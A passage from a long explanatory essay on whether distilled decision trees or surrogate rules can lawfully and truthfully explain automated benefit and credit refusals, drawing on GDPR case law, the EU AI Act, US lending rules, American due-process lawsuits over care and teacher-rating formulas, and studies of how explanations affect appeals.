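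If the published rule is binding, the office also has a reason to make it too strict. The rule "refuse everyone" would never oblige it to pay anybody. More subtly, the office could shift the tree's errors to the approved applicants, as in the last row of the table at the start of this section. Fidelity among the refused would then be 100%, but the tree would be stricter than the office's real practice, and refused applicants couldn't learn from it that the network had approved 500 people whom the tree would refuse. So the office should also publish fidelity among the approved, even though those people have nothing to contest.

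The extra grants may also go to the wrong households. In Eshbaugh's test on medical insurance costs, a weighted sum matched a network closely (R² of 0.92) but predicted the actual costs less well than a weighted sum fitted directly to the data (R² of 0.67 against 0.78). A tree that describes the network well could likewise predict poorly who needs a grant. Once the tree is used to decide several hundred cases a year, the office should test it as it would test a replacement, by following what happens to the households.

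## What the law requires an explanation to say

Marta's city is in the European Union, so the office has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) whichever kind of rule it chooses. Article 22 limits when an organisation may leave a decision to a machine, and Article 15 lets people find out how the machine reached it. Neither article mentions distillation, but in February 2025 the EU's highest court set out what an explanation has to contain. The office can meet those requirements much more easily with a replacement rule than with a surrogate.

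### When a machine may decide alone

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

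A hardship grant isn't a contract, and people behind on rent can't easily refuse consent to the office they depend on. The office therefore needs a law that authorises automated decisions on grants. Without such a law, Marta can object that a machine shouldn't have decided her case, however well the office explains the refusal. If the law exists, her right to human review depends on the safeguards it contains.

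These requirements don't depend on how complicated the system is. If the four-line tree decides applications with no official involved, Article 22 applies to it just as it applies to the network.

Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. People can also get a copy of the data the organisation holds on them.

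Organisations used to avoid these duties by splitting the work. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German credit agency calculated a loan applicant's score, and a bank refused the loan. The agency could say it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. If Marta's office bought scores from a company and nearly always followed them, the company would owe her an explanation too.

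### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her any more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to this information, CK had very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had concluded the opposite.

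In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city held that the agency had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new since. CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna then asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose, and the expert listed four things:

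- the personal data used for each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the agency had given CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and the six months after hers.

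The expert evidently had a points system in mind, like the bail rule of Jung and colleagues. The list suits Marta's tree equally well. Her data are in the file, the tree is the formula, its limits mark the intervals, and her path shows how each of her figures counted. A neural network usually has no such intervals, and the effect of one input depends on the others. The office could still complete the expert's list using a surrogate rule, but the formula and the values would then come from the surrogate.

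The Vienna court believed that the agency's account could be verified only with disclosure on this scale. Without verification, it argued, the right of access would be useless, because organisations could supply false information. It therefore asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can tell whether the decision was really based on that information. It sent its questions in early 2022. The case was then on hold until the SCHUFA judgment, and the Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK won her first ruling.

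### What was actually applied

The Court of Justice held that people may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a particular result. The organisation must provide it in a concise and easily intelligible form, and people must be able to understand which of their data it used. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the organisation from these duties. The court reasoned that people who don't understand what led to a decision can't make full use of their right to contest it.

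A replacement rule meets this requirement almost by definition, since the tree is the procedure that the office applied to Marta's file. If the tree is only a surrogate for the network that made the decision, it is harder to describe as "actually applied," because nobody applied it to her file.

The judges cite official guidelines under which organisations should find simple ways to convey their criteria and need not disclose the full algorithm. The office could therefore fairly answer that the court wants simple explanations, and that any simple account of a network leaves something out. A simplified account can still be true, but a surrogate that always makes the same decision as the network may give the wrong reason, and then it describes a principle that the office never applied.

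So an office that relies on a surrogate would need to use Marta's own file to test the reason it gives. It would also have to name any data that the network used but the tree leaves out.

### Neither a formula nor every step

According to the judgment, an organisation can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. A printout of the network's weights would therefore not meet the duty either.

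It could also rule out some replacement rules. If an office decided grants with a tree as large as Farooq and Iqbal's, a full printout would be accurate but hardly concise. The office could give Marta only her own path, which would probably be short enough. It is less clear whether a weighted sum, such as the one in the ORCAID example, would be ruled out. It is a formula, but not a very complex one, and most people could follow it with a worked example.

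The court ruled only that the formula was not a sufficient explanation by itself, so an office can still supply it along with a plain summary. But the judgment gives people no clear right to the whole formula. The requirement is meant to protect them from useless detail, but it may also keep the formula from someone with a lawyer or a statistician who could use it.

Article 15 doesn't require the office to justify its policy either. The office has to tell Marta that savings above 2,000 euros led to the refusal, but not why the limit is 2,000 rather than 3,000. Górski and Dignum and colleagues want organisations to give reasons in support of a decision, but that duty would have to come from another source, such as the national law that governs public offices.

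### What different data would have changed

For the kind of profiling CK had experienced, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. They said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

The suggestion weakens the case for a surrogate, because the office can answer this question without one by changing a figure in Marta's file and running the network again. It should do so even if it has a surrogate, since the duty concerns what would really have changed the decision. LORE's rules for reversing a decision failed so often that a letter based on one could easily be false.

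With a replacement rule, the office can read the answer off the rule, and Marta can check it.

A correct answer could satisfy the law and still leave Marta unable to show the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof about neighbouring errors applies equally to legally required and voluntary counterfactuals. The court wants explanations to let people contest decisions "effectively", but it didn't examine whether counterfactuals do.

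### When the explanation and the decision disagree

The court also addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and the phone operator's decision to refuse her. If the agency had sent the operator a profile that it never gave CK, she was entitled to see it. The agency also had to explain the procedure and principles behind the actual result, and why that result differed from the one it had told her about.

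An office that uses a surrogate rule can easily end up in the agency's position. Whenever the tree would have paid an applicant whom the network refused, the applicant gets a refusal letter with an explanation that supports approval. The applicant could demand an account of the difference, and the office couldn't give one from the tree, because the difference comes from whatever the tree left out. The office therefore also has a legal reason to compare the tree and the network on every file before sending any letter.

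A replacement rule creates no such gap unless a later step, such as a monthly spending cap, can overturn its decision. In that case, the explanation has to cover that step too.

### Who checks the explanation

The judges never said outright whether people must be able to verify an explanation. They combined this question with others and answered them all by requiring the organisation to explain what it actually did. They did say that people have a right to check the accuracy of their data, but they derived it from the general right of access in Article 15. Marta can therefore insist on seeing the savings figure in her file, but she may have to take it on trust that the network refused her because of that figure.

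Unusually, the agency's account contradicted the decision so plainly that CK, or anyone else, could see something was wrong. A surrogate that reaches the right decision for the wrong reason shows no such contradiction. The flattering rules that Aïvodji and colleagues fitted to individual women would breach the duty to describe what the organisation actually did, but none of the women could have discovered the breach from her own file.

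Someone with access to the system has to do the checking, and the last part of the judgment makes this possible. If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice found that an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't fix the result in advance for every case.

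This reduces one attraction of surrogate rules, that the owner can explain a network without revealing it. The owner may still be able to withhold the network from Marta, but not from an authority that needs it to decide what she may see. In principle, the authority could then run her file through the network and compare the result with her letter. It would need staff who know how to do this, and people won't request the check unless they suspect a problem.

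Secrecy should matter less when a public office uses a replacement rule, since the council would publish the tree anyway. A private lender might resist disclosure more strongly for a short rule than for a network, because a few sentences can reveal all of a four-line tree but very little of a network. The same procedure would apply, and the authority would have to weigh the lender's interest in keeping the rule secret against the applicant's interest in the only completely true explanation.

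### A readable rule still needs a person

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers' accounts automatically, with too little explanation and nobody checking the decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, CNIL, reports that the case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European office is in Amsterdam.

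Uber's system temporarily suspended accounts when it flagged possible fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, either temporarily or permanently. The Dutch authority classed these decisions as automated because no human took part in them, and as serious because a blocked driver can't earn money through the platform. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the process. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations. It has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

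It was Uber's third fine from this complaint. CNIL lists the earlier two as €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024, for sending data outside the EU.

If the decision survives the appeal, it will be a warning that a readable rule isn't enough. A driver could fully understand a rule as simple as "Block drivers whose ratings stay too low" and still have nobody to tell that the bad ratings came from one malicious group of passengers. Publishing the rule wouldn't have cured the breach of Article 22, because the breach was the lack of human involvement.

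Under the official guidelines that the court cites in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the human reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision. An office can easily overlook this after replacing its network with a tree. Without a procedure for exceptions, a caseworker could only work through the tree again and would have to ignore Marta's locked account, so the review would do little to help her.

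### A second right to an explanation

The GDPR's right applies only when a decision is fully automated or someone draws strongly on an automated score. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an official makes the final choice. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

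The duty to explain under Article 86 falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on the company that built it. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Marta would normally use the GDPR. Her cousin, whose application a caseworker refused after reading the network's advice, might need Article 86.

If the office gave the cousin a surrogate rule, it could help describe the network's advice, though all the doubts about whether the rule is true would still apply. But it wouldn't show how much weight the caseworker gave that advice, which is what the cousin most needs to know about the network's role. A replacement rule wouldn't show this either if the caseworker was free to ignore it, so the caseworker would have to record that weight.

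#### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Guides to the Act tend to give an application date without accounting for the Act's recent amendment. For example, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, based on the original timetable. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, so the date has to come from the amended text.

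Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III are postponed to 2 December 2027. Article 113, which contains the timetable, still sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists exceptions. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which isn't among the exceptions.

That settles the date but not whether anyone can use the right yet. There are two obstacles:

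- Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the provision that classes the systems in Annex III as high-risk, Article 6(2), is in Section 1 of Chapter III. It doesn't apply until December 2027. An organisation could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then.
- Article 111(2) exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start. The Act applies to them only if the design of the system changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes organisations that use a system as well as those that build it. Every system in use today was, of course, in use before December 2027.

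If the second obstacle is read literally, Article 86 is in force but binds nobody. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so Marta's cousin might have to wait nearly four years.

There is a decent argument against such a literal reading. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the postponement by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and they describe the exemption mainly as a grace period for providers, who would otherwise need new certification. Telling a person why their application failed doesn't require a technical standard. The Parliament and Council also left Article 86 out of the postponement, although they could easily have included it. A court might therefore let people use Article 86 now, but an applicant who has a claim under the GDPR would be unwise to rely on Article 86 instead.

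The exemption also has an awkward effect on distillation. If an office replaced its network with a tree in 2028, this would probably count as a significant change in design and bring the office under the Act at once, while an office that kept its unreadable network could wait until 2030. The switch might instead take the office outside the Act if the tree no longer counted as AI, since the Act isn't meant to cover systems that follow rules defined solely by people. A tree distilled from a network's behaviour doesn't fit that description very well, though one that the council had rewritten line by line might.

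### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The amendment to the AI Act is already law, but the separate GDPR amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus" is not.

The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it states when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Supporters see this as a useful clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, fears that automated decisions would become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention would become a formality.

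A less noticeable change might affect Marta more. EDRi points out that organisations could refuse requests for access, delay them or charge for them on several new grounds, including that a request isn't exclusively about data protection. Marta wants her file so that she can contest the decision about her grant, and an uncooperative office might call that an improper purpose. If that argument succeeded, she could lose the information that the Court of Justice considers necessary for contesting a decision.

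The member states seem to have been unenthusiastic about rewriting Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure. The governments agreed on their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's work paused because of disagreements within its largest political group. For now, Articles 15 and 22 remain as the court interpreted them.

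### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender must give the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered. It can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

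The official commentary on Regulation B includes a method for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. In this invented example, an applicant needs 140 points and has 95:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Shortfall |
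|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Debts compared with income | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Record of payments | 50 | 45 | none |

The lender would list a short credit history and high debts as its reasons. It wouldn't have to say how long a history would have been enough or why a short one counts against applicants. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

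With a replacement rule, such as a points table or a tree, the lender can read the reasons directly from the rule. A neural network does not give separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate the contributions with a method such as SHAP. These estimates are a kind of surrogate, which raises the same question as in Europe of whether they are true of the individual applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, took the view in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less readable models. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form when the real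 reason is different.

The two circulars are weak support for a complaint, whether or not the bureau keeps them, because they only set out how the bureau reads the law. The bureau has also become much more willing to withdraw its guidance, and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 alone. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons is stronger support, because it comes from the Act and the regulation, and applicants can sue under the Act themselves. However, that duty covers only credit. An American refused a benefit by a public office, as Marta was, would have to rely on other law, including the constitutional right to due process.

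Other jurisdictions combine explanation and human review differently. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction on automated decisions with broader permission, except where they involve sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. California's privacy regulations, completed in September 2025, give businesses until 1 January 2027 to start notifying people before using automated technology for significant decisions such as lending or hiring. People will also be able to ask about the logic and how the business used the output in their case. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, requires a statement of the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. In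 2025 legislators postponed the law from February to the end of June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so the rights applicants eventually have may differ from those in the 2024 text.

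## What people do when they can see the rule

Some Americans who lost benefits or jobs because of a formula have sued under the constitutional right to due process, and their lawsuits are the best evidence of whether seeing a rule helps people win. Experts designed the Arkansas formula, while those in Idaho and Houston were statistical models fitted to past records. None was a modern neural network, and all could have been written down as explicit rules, but Idaho and Houston kept important parts secret. Once lawyers could examine the Arkansas and Idaho formulas, they found serious errors in both.

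### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays caregivers to help disabled people on low incomes wash, dress and eat at home. For about 17 years, a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm called RUGs to make this decision. *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a Supreme Court of Arkansas ruling, describes how RUGs used the answers to a 286-question assessment to put each person in one of 23 tiers. The tier determined the hours, from 6 to 81 a week, and nurses couldn't move anyone to a different tier.

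Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with all daily activities, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Louella Jones went from 40 to 19 and testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare her own meals. The state had told people almost nothing. A letter in December 2015 said that the program was getting a new name and that their services would stay the same.

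Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas learned much more by suing. The Markup (2020) reports that the company implementing the tool had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, told Axios that the state had also never projected how large the cuts would be (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

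The formula was hard to read even once people had it. It takes up about 20 printed pages and uses about 60 descriptions of a person's condition, according to Colin Lecher's article *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). One description was "foot problems", and an assessor recorded none for someone whose foot had been amputated. A person who didn't know that this entry affected their hours of care would have little reason to correct it.

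The seven plaintiffs won in the state courts on their argument that the state had adopted the algorithm without proper notice, not on these errors. A judge temporarily stopped the state from cutting their hours. In May 2018, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court barred the state from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The court also ordered the department to publish how many people it had assessed each month.

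The state then proposed the same method again, with proper notice. Disabled people testified against it, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes a subcommittee chairman telling them it was "not the system we want". The subcommittee approved the rules anyway. The court lifted its ban, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

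Arkansas soon switched to a less complex system that still used algorithms, but the simplicity did not protect people from harsher rules. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that the new system classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal.

### A budget formula in Idaho

Idaho's formula was much easier to follow. It set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, and *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) explains how it worked. An assessor filled in a form about the person's needs. The software started from a fixed amount, then added or subtracted dollars for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation,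 among other adjustments.

People received their completed calculations, so they could check the addition. But they couldn't tell why their budgets had fallen since the year before, or where the dollar amounts came from. According to Lecher's article, some budgets dropped by as much as 42%, and the state called its formula a trade secret.

After a court ordered the state to release documents, the plaintiffs could examine how it had built the tool. The state had started with 3,512 records and thrown out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Hundreds more had ID numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The software ended up using 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. One region was substantially under-represented.

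State staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but nobody had checked how many budgets were actually too low. Until the state abolished the option, people could ask for a human to reconsider their budget, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered went up.

Even a readable formula wouldn't have revealed these faults, because a line that subtracts $3,190.68 looks the same whether it was calculated from good records or bad ones. Anyone who wants to contest a distilled tree would likewise need to know both its rules and the data and method that produced them.

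The appeals process couldn't make up for a bad formula. Hearing officers had no power to change a budget, and managers could raise one only if "health and safety" required it, which nobody had defined. Assessors scored each person's abilities in a booklet, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at their booklet, but they couldn't copy it or use it at a hearing. One coordinator said that most of her clients couldn't read the notice. Of the participants, 859 had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them.

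The court held that the tool's unreliability violated due process. It ordered the state to draw up plans with the plaintiffs' lawyers to improve the tool and test it regularly. The state also had to let people use the relevant parts of the booklet in appeals, define "health and safety" in writing, and find each person a competent representative before confirming a budget cut. Earlier orders had restored budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels.

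The two sides settled, agreeing to have a new tool designed with an outside consultant and the participants' input. The design might take two years, according to Justia's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. They later returned to the US District Court for the District of Idaho because the state wanted to stop the release of the user's manual for its new assessment.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

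The district gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. SAS kept the equations and code secret, even from the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas noted that the district had never verified the scores and had conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce them. The union's expert couldn't either, even with far more access than a teacher would have.

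If someone found a mistake, the district wouldn't promptly correct it, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. A teacher would therefore need the data behind every score to check one. The tree in Marta's case doesn't have this problem, because her result depends only on her own file.

The court considered two complaints separately. It ruled that the teachers were entitled to go to trial on the complaint that a score might be miscalculated, because they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation". The court didn't want to force SAS to reveal its secrets, and reasoned that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the agency has to give up the policy of using it.

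The teachers' other complaint was that even a correctly calculated score was a poor measure of teaching. The court rejected this because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results. It also rejected their claims that the system was too vague and treated them unequally.

The ruling did not ban anything, but the case ended in a settlement in October 2017, without the teachers ever seeing the formula. The American Federation of Teachers said that in practice the settlement stopped the district from using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

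### What a readable rule would have changed

A four-line tree would have saved these plaintiffs some work by showing them at once whether cerebral palsy counted or what a teacher's score depended on. In September 2026, two Nebraska parents told a state committee that they had found, without suing, seven errors in how officials calculated care for people with developmental disabilities, according to News From The States. Both parents are mental health professionals, so they weren't typical applicants.

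Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designed the system Arkansas used, doesn't think people need to understand such formulas. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told Lecher. He thinks more detail serves the public better and that people eventually have to trust the experts. But a washing machine's owner can see whether the clothes are clean, while Jones, who knew that 19 hours weren't enough for her, couldn't tell whether the state had miscalculated or had decided to pay for less.

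If the state has decided to pay for less, a readable rule shows people what to object to but doesn't necessarily give them a legal claim. Arkansas lost in court because it gave inadequate notice, and Houston was in trouble because nobody could check its calculations. The court in Idaho went further and held that the formula itself was too unreliable, but the proof came from records of how the state had built it. An applicant who thinks a 2,000-euro savings limit is too low may have to persuade the city council. Upturn, an American research and advocacy group, makes a similar point about home care, arguing that a better formula can't settle whether people should have a right to care at all.

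Winning is also slow and expensive. The Idaho court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years of work on a case that wasn't over. In *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020) reviewed a decade of similar American lawsuits. They found that results were mixed, and that relief almost always comes late and can be temporary.

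These cases can't show how often a readable rule changes the outcome, because nobody has compared what happens to similar people with and without one. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) did not even find a study of what happened to any individual whose case was triaged, advised on or decided with AI assistance in a UK justice setting.

### What people ask for

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain, about what they would want if they had to contest a decision. The researchers used a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed, which estimates how likely it is that a reported home is an illegal holiday rental.

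Each person read a letter warning them that they had broken the rules and could face a penalty of up to €21,750. They also received an information sheet about the system, with a list of the facts that had raised their risk score. The street added 3.87 to the score, an anonymous report added 2.5 and the floor area added 0.63. The researchers modelled the list on the output of SHAP.

Everyone wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but the list didn't explain this in a way they could use. One person said, "Don't give me these numbers," and asked for the concrete reason instead. People wanted to know what they had supposedly done and which policy it broke.

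A decision tree would be clearer than a list of weights, but it might not give these people the answer they wanted. Suppose the tree's rule was "If the report is anonymous, the street is central and the flat is small, investigate." The owner could understand this rule and still have no evidence of wrongdoing to rebut, because none of those facts is illegal. Marta's tree is different if the council has made its savings limit a condition of the grant, because disproving the savings figure would then remove the reason for refusing her.

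Interest in the system's inner workings depended on what people already knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly didn't want technical details, because they couldn't see how they would use them. Only the two participants, out of 21, who had worked on fairness in AI were ready to question how engineers had built the model. Some people began to question the system itself, but only when they imagined being flagged without having rented out their home.

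Many people wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They also thought it would be more realistic to challenge the system as a group, since several people with similar letters could spot a pattern of errors. They objected to having to correct the AI's mistakes at all, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

These were reactions to an invented letter, so they show what people think they would need, not what would have worked. But they fit well with the Arkansas and Idaho cases, in which lawyers and groups of people with similar cuts found what no individual could have found alone.

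Experts draw similar distinctions. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 AI regulation specialists. They asked each to sort 40 cards describing ways to explain or challenge a decision, then advise an imaginary person whom the French benefits agency had flagged for possible fraud. The agency's real model covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and is far simpler than a neural network.

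The specialists distinguished describing how a system works from justifying it, and individual complaints from collective ones. They also warned that explanations and appeals do little good if the policy behind the system is flawed. For example, civil society organisations alleged in 2024 that the French model discriminated against marginalised groups. A correct explanation of one household's score would not have fixed such discrimination.

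Schmude and colleagues also point to earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether explanations make people question a system. In one, explanations made people feel better informed but didn't lead them to question the decision process as a whole. In another, counterfactual explanations exposed inconsistencies, which led people to challenge the system. People may need to see something odd, like the borrower who would have got a loan by asking for 38 more, before they object.

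### Simple models and unnoticed mistakes

People don't always notice something odd in a model, even when they can read it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021 as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants guessed the prices of flats in New York City with help from a model. The model used two facts about each flat for some participants and eight for others. Some could see how much each fact counted, while others saw only the model's prediction.

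The researchers asked people to predict the price the model would give a new flat, and measured how closely they followed its estimates. The study included some unusual flats whose prices the model got badly wrong.

People who could see the two-fact model were best at predicting its output. This favours short rules, because someone who can work out what a rule should have decided can tell when an official has misapplied it. But people didn't follow the readable model significantly more closely than the hidden one, and those who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded participants. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers pointed out that a flat had an unusual combination of features.

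The participants were paid small amounts to estimate prices and had no stake in the model's decisions, whereas Marta knows her own circumstances and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The finding may apply better to the caseworker reviewing her appeal, who could focus so much on following the tree that they miss a locked savings account. A note on the file saying what is unusual about the household might help.

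### When explanations reduce appeals

An explanation can also persuade people not to appeal at all. A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read neither. According to the November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the average intention to appeal, on a seven-point scale, was:

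| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation. People who received an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing on average.

Whether this is good depends on who stops appealing. In an invented example, an office refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, half of each group appeals. With explanations, total appeals fall from 500 to 350, but that figure is compatible with very different results:

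| | Appeals from people wrongly refused | Appeals from people rightly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 |
| Explanation discourages everyone equally | 35 | 315 |
| Explanation discourages only people with no case | 50 | 300 |
| Explanation also helps people find mistakes | 90 | 260 |

In the last row, the explanation works as supporters of readable rules hope. In the second row, it deprives 15 people of a chance to get what they were owed, even though everyone may feel the process was fairer.

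The Dublin experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the ruling was imaginary and nobody knows which appeals would have succeeded. It did find that the feeling of being treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This is worrying because, if people respond mainly to the courtesy of an explanation, a misleading one might calm them just as well. The players in Koster and colleagues' game also preferred the mechanism that came with the fuller explanation, though they had no way to check it.

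When a decision is right, accepting it spares people a stressful appeal and leaves caseworkers more time for other appeals. But in Idaho, 62% of the budgets that humans reconsidered went up, so many people would have received less money if an explanation had persuaded them not to ask for a review.

An office could find out how its explanations affect appeals by counting both the appeals it receives and those that succeed. It would also need to recheck a random sample of uncontested refusals. If 2% of those were wrong before the office began sending out its rule and 4% were wrong afterwards, the rule would be discouraging people who had good grounds to appeal. Researchers could test for the same effect in an experiment by planting errors in some files and seeing who finds them.

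### Gaming a published rule

People can also use a published rule to work out what to change. The publisher of the scoring booklet in Idaho argued for secrecy partly for this reason, warning of "teaching to the test". The court agreed this was a concern but thought the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed it.

The standard model of the problem comes from *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues. The decision maker publishes a rule *f*, where *f*(*z*) is 1 if the rule approves a person with the facts *z* and 0 if it doesn't. Someone whose true facts are *x* can present *z* instead, at a cost *c*(*x*, *z*). If approval is worth *B* to them, they choose the *z* with the highest value of

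*B* × *f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*)

The decision maker moves first and should therefore choose a rule that still works after everyone has responded to it.

Suppose a grant is worth 900 euros and the office refuses anyone with savings above 2,000. An applicant can move money to a relative's account, and each euro moved costs the equivalent of 50 cents in trouble and risk. Someone with savings *s* above 2,000 gains by doing this if 0.5 × (*s* − 2,000) is less than 900, so the limit is in effect 3,800.

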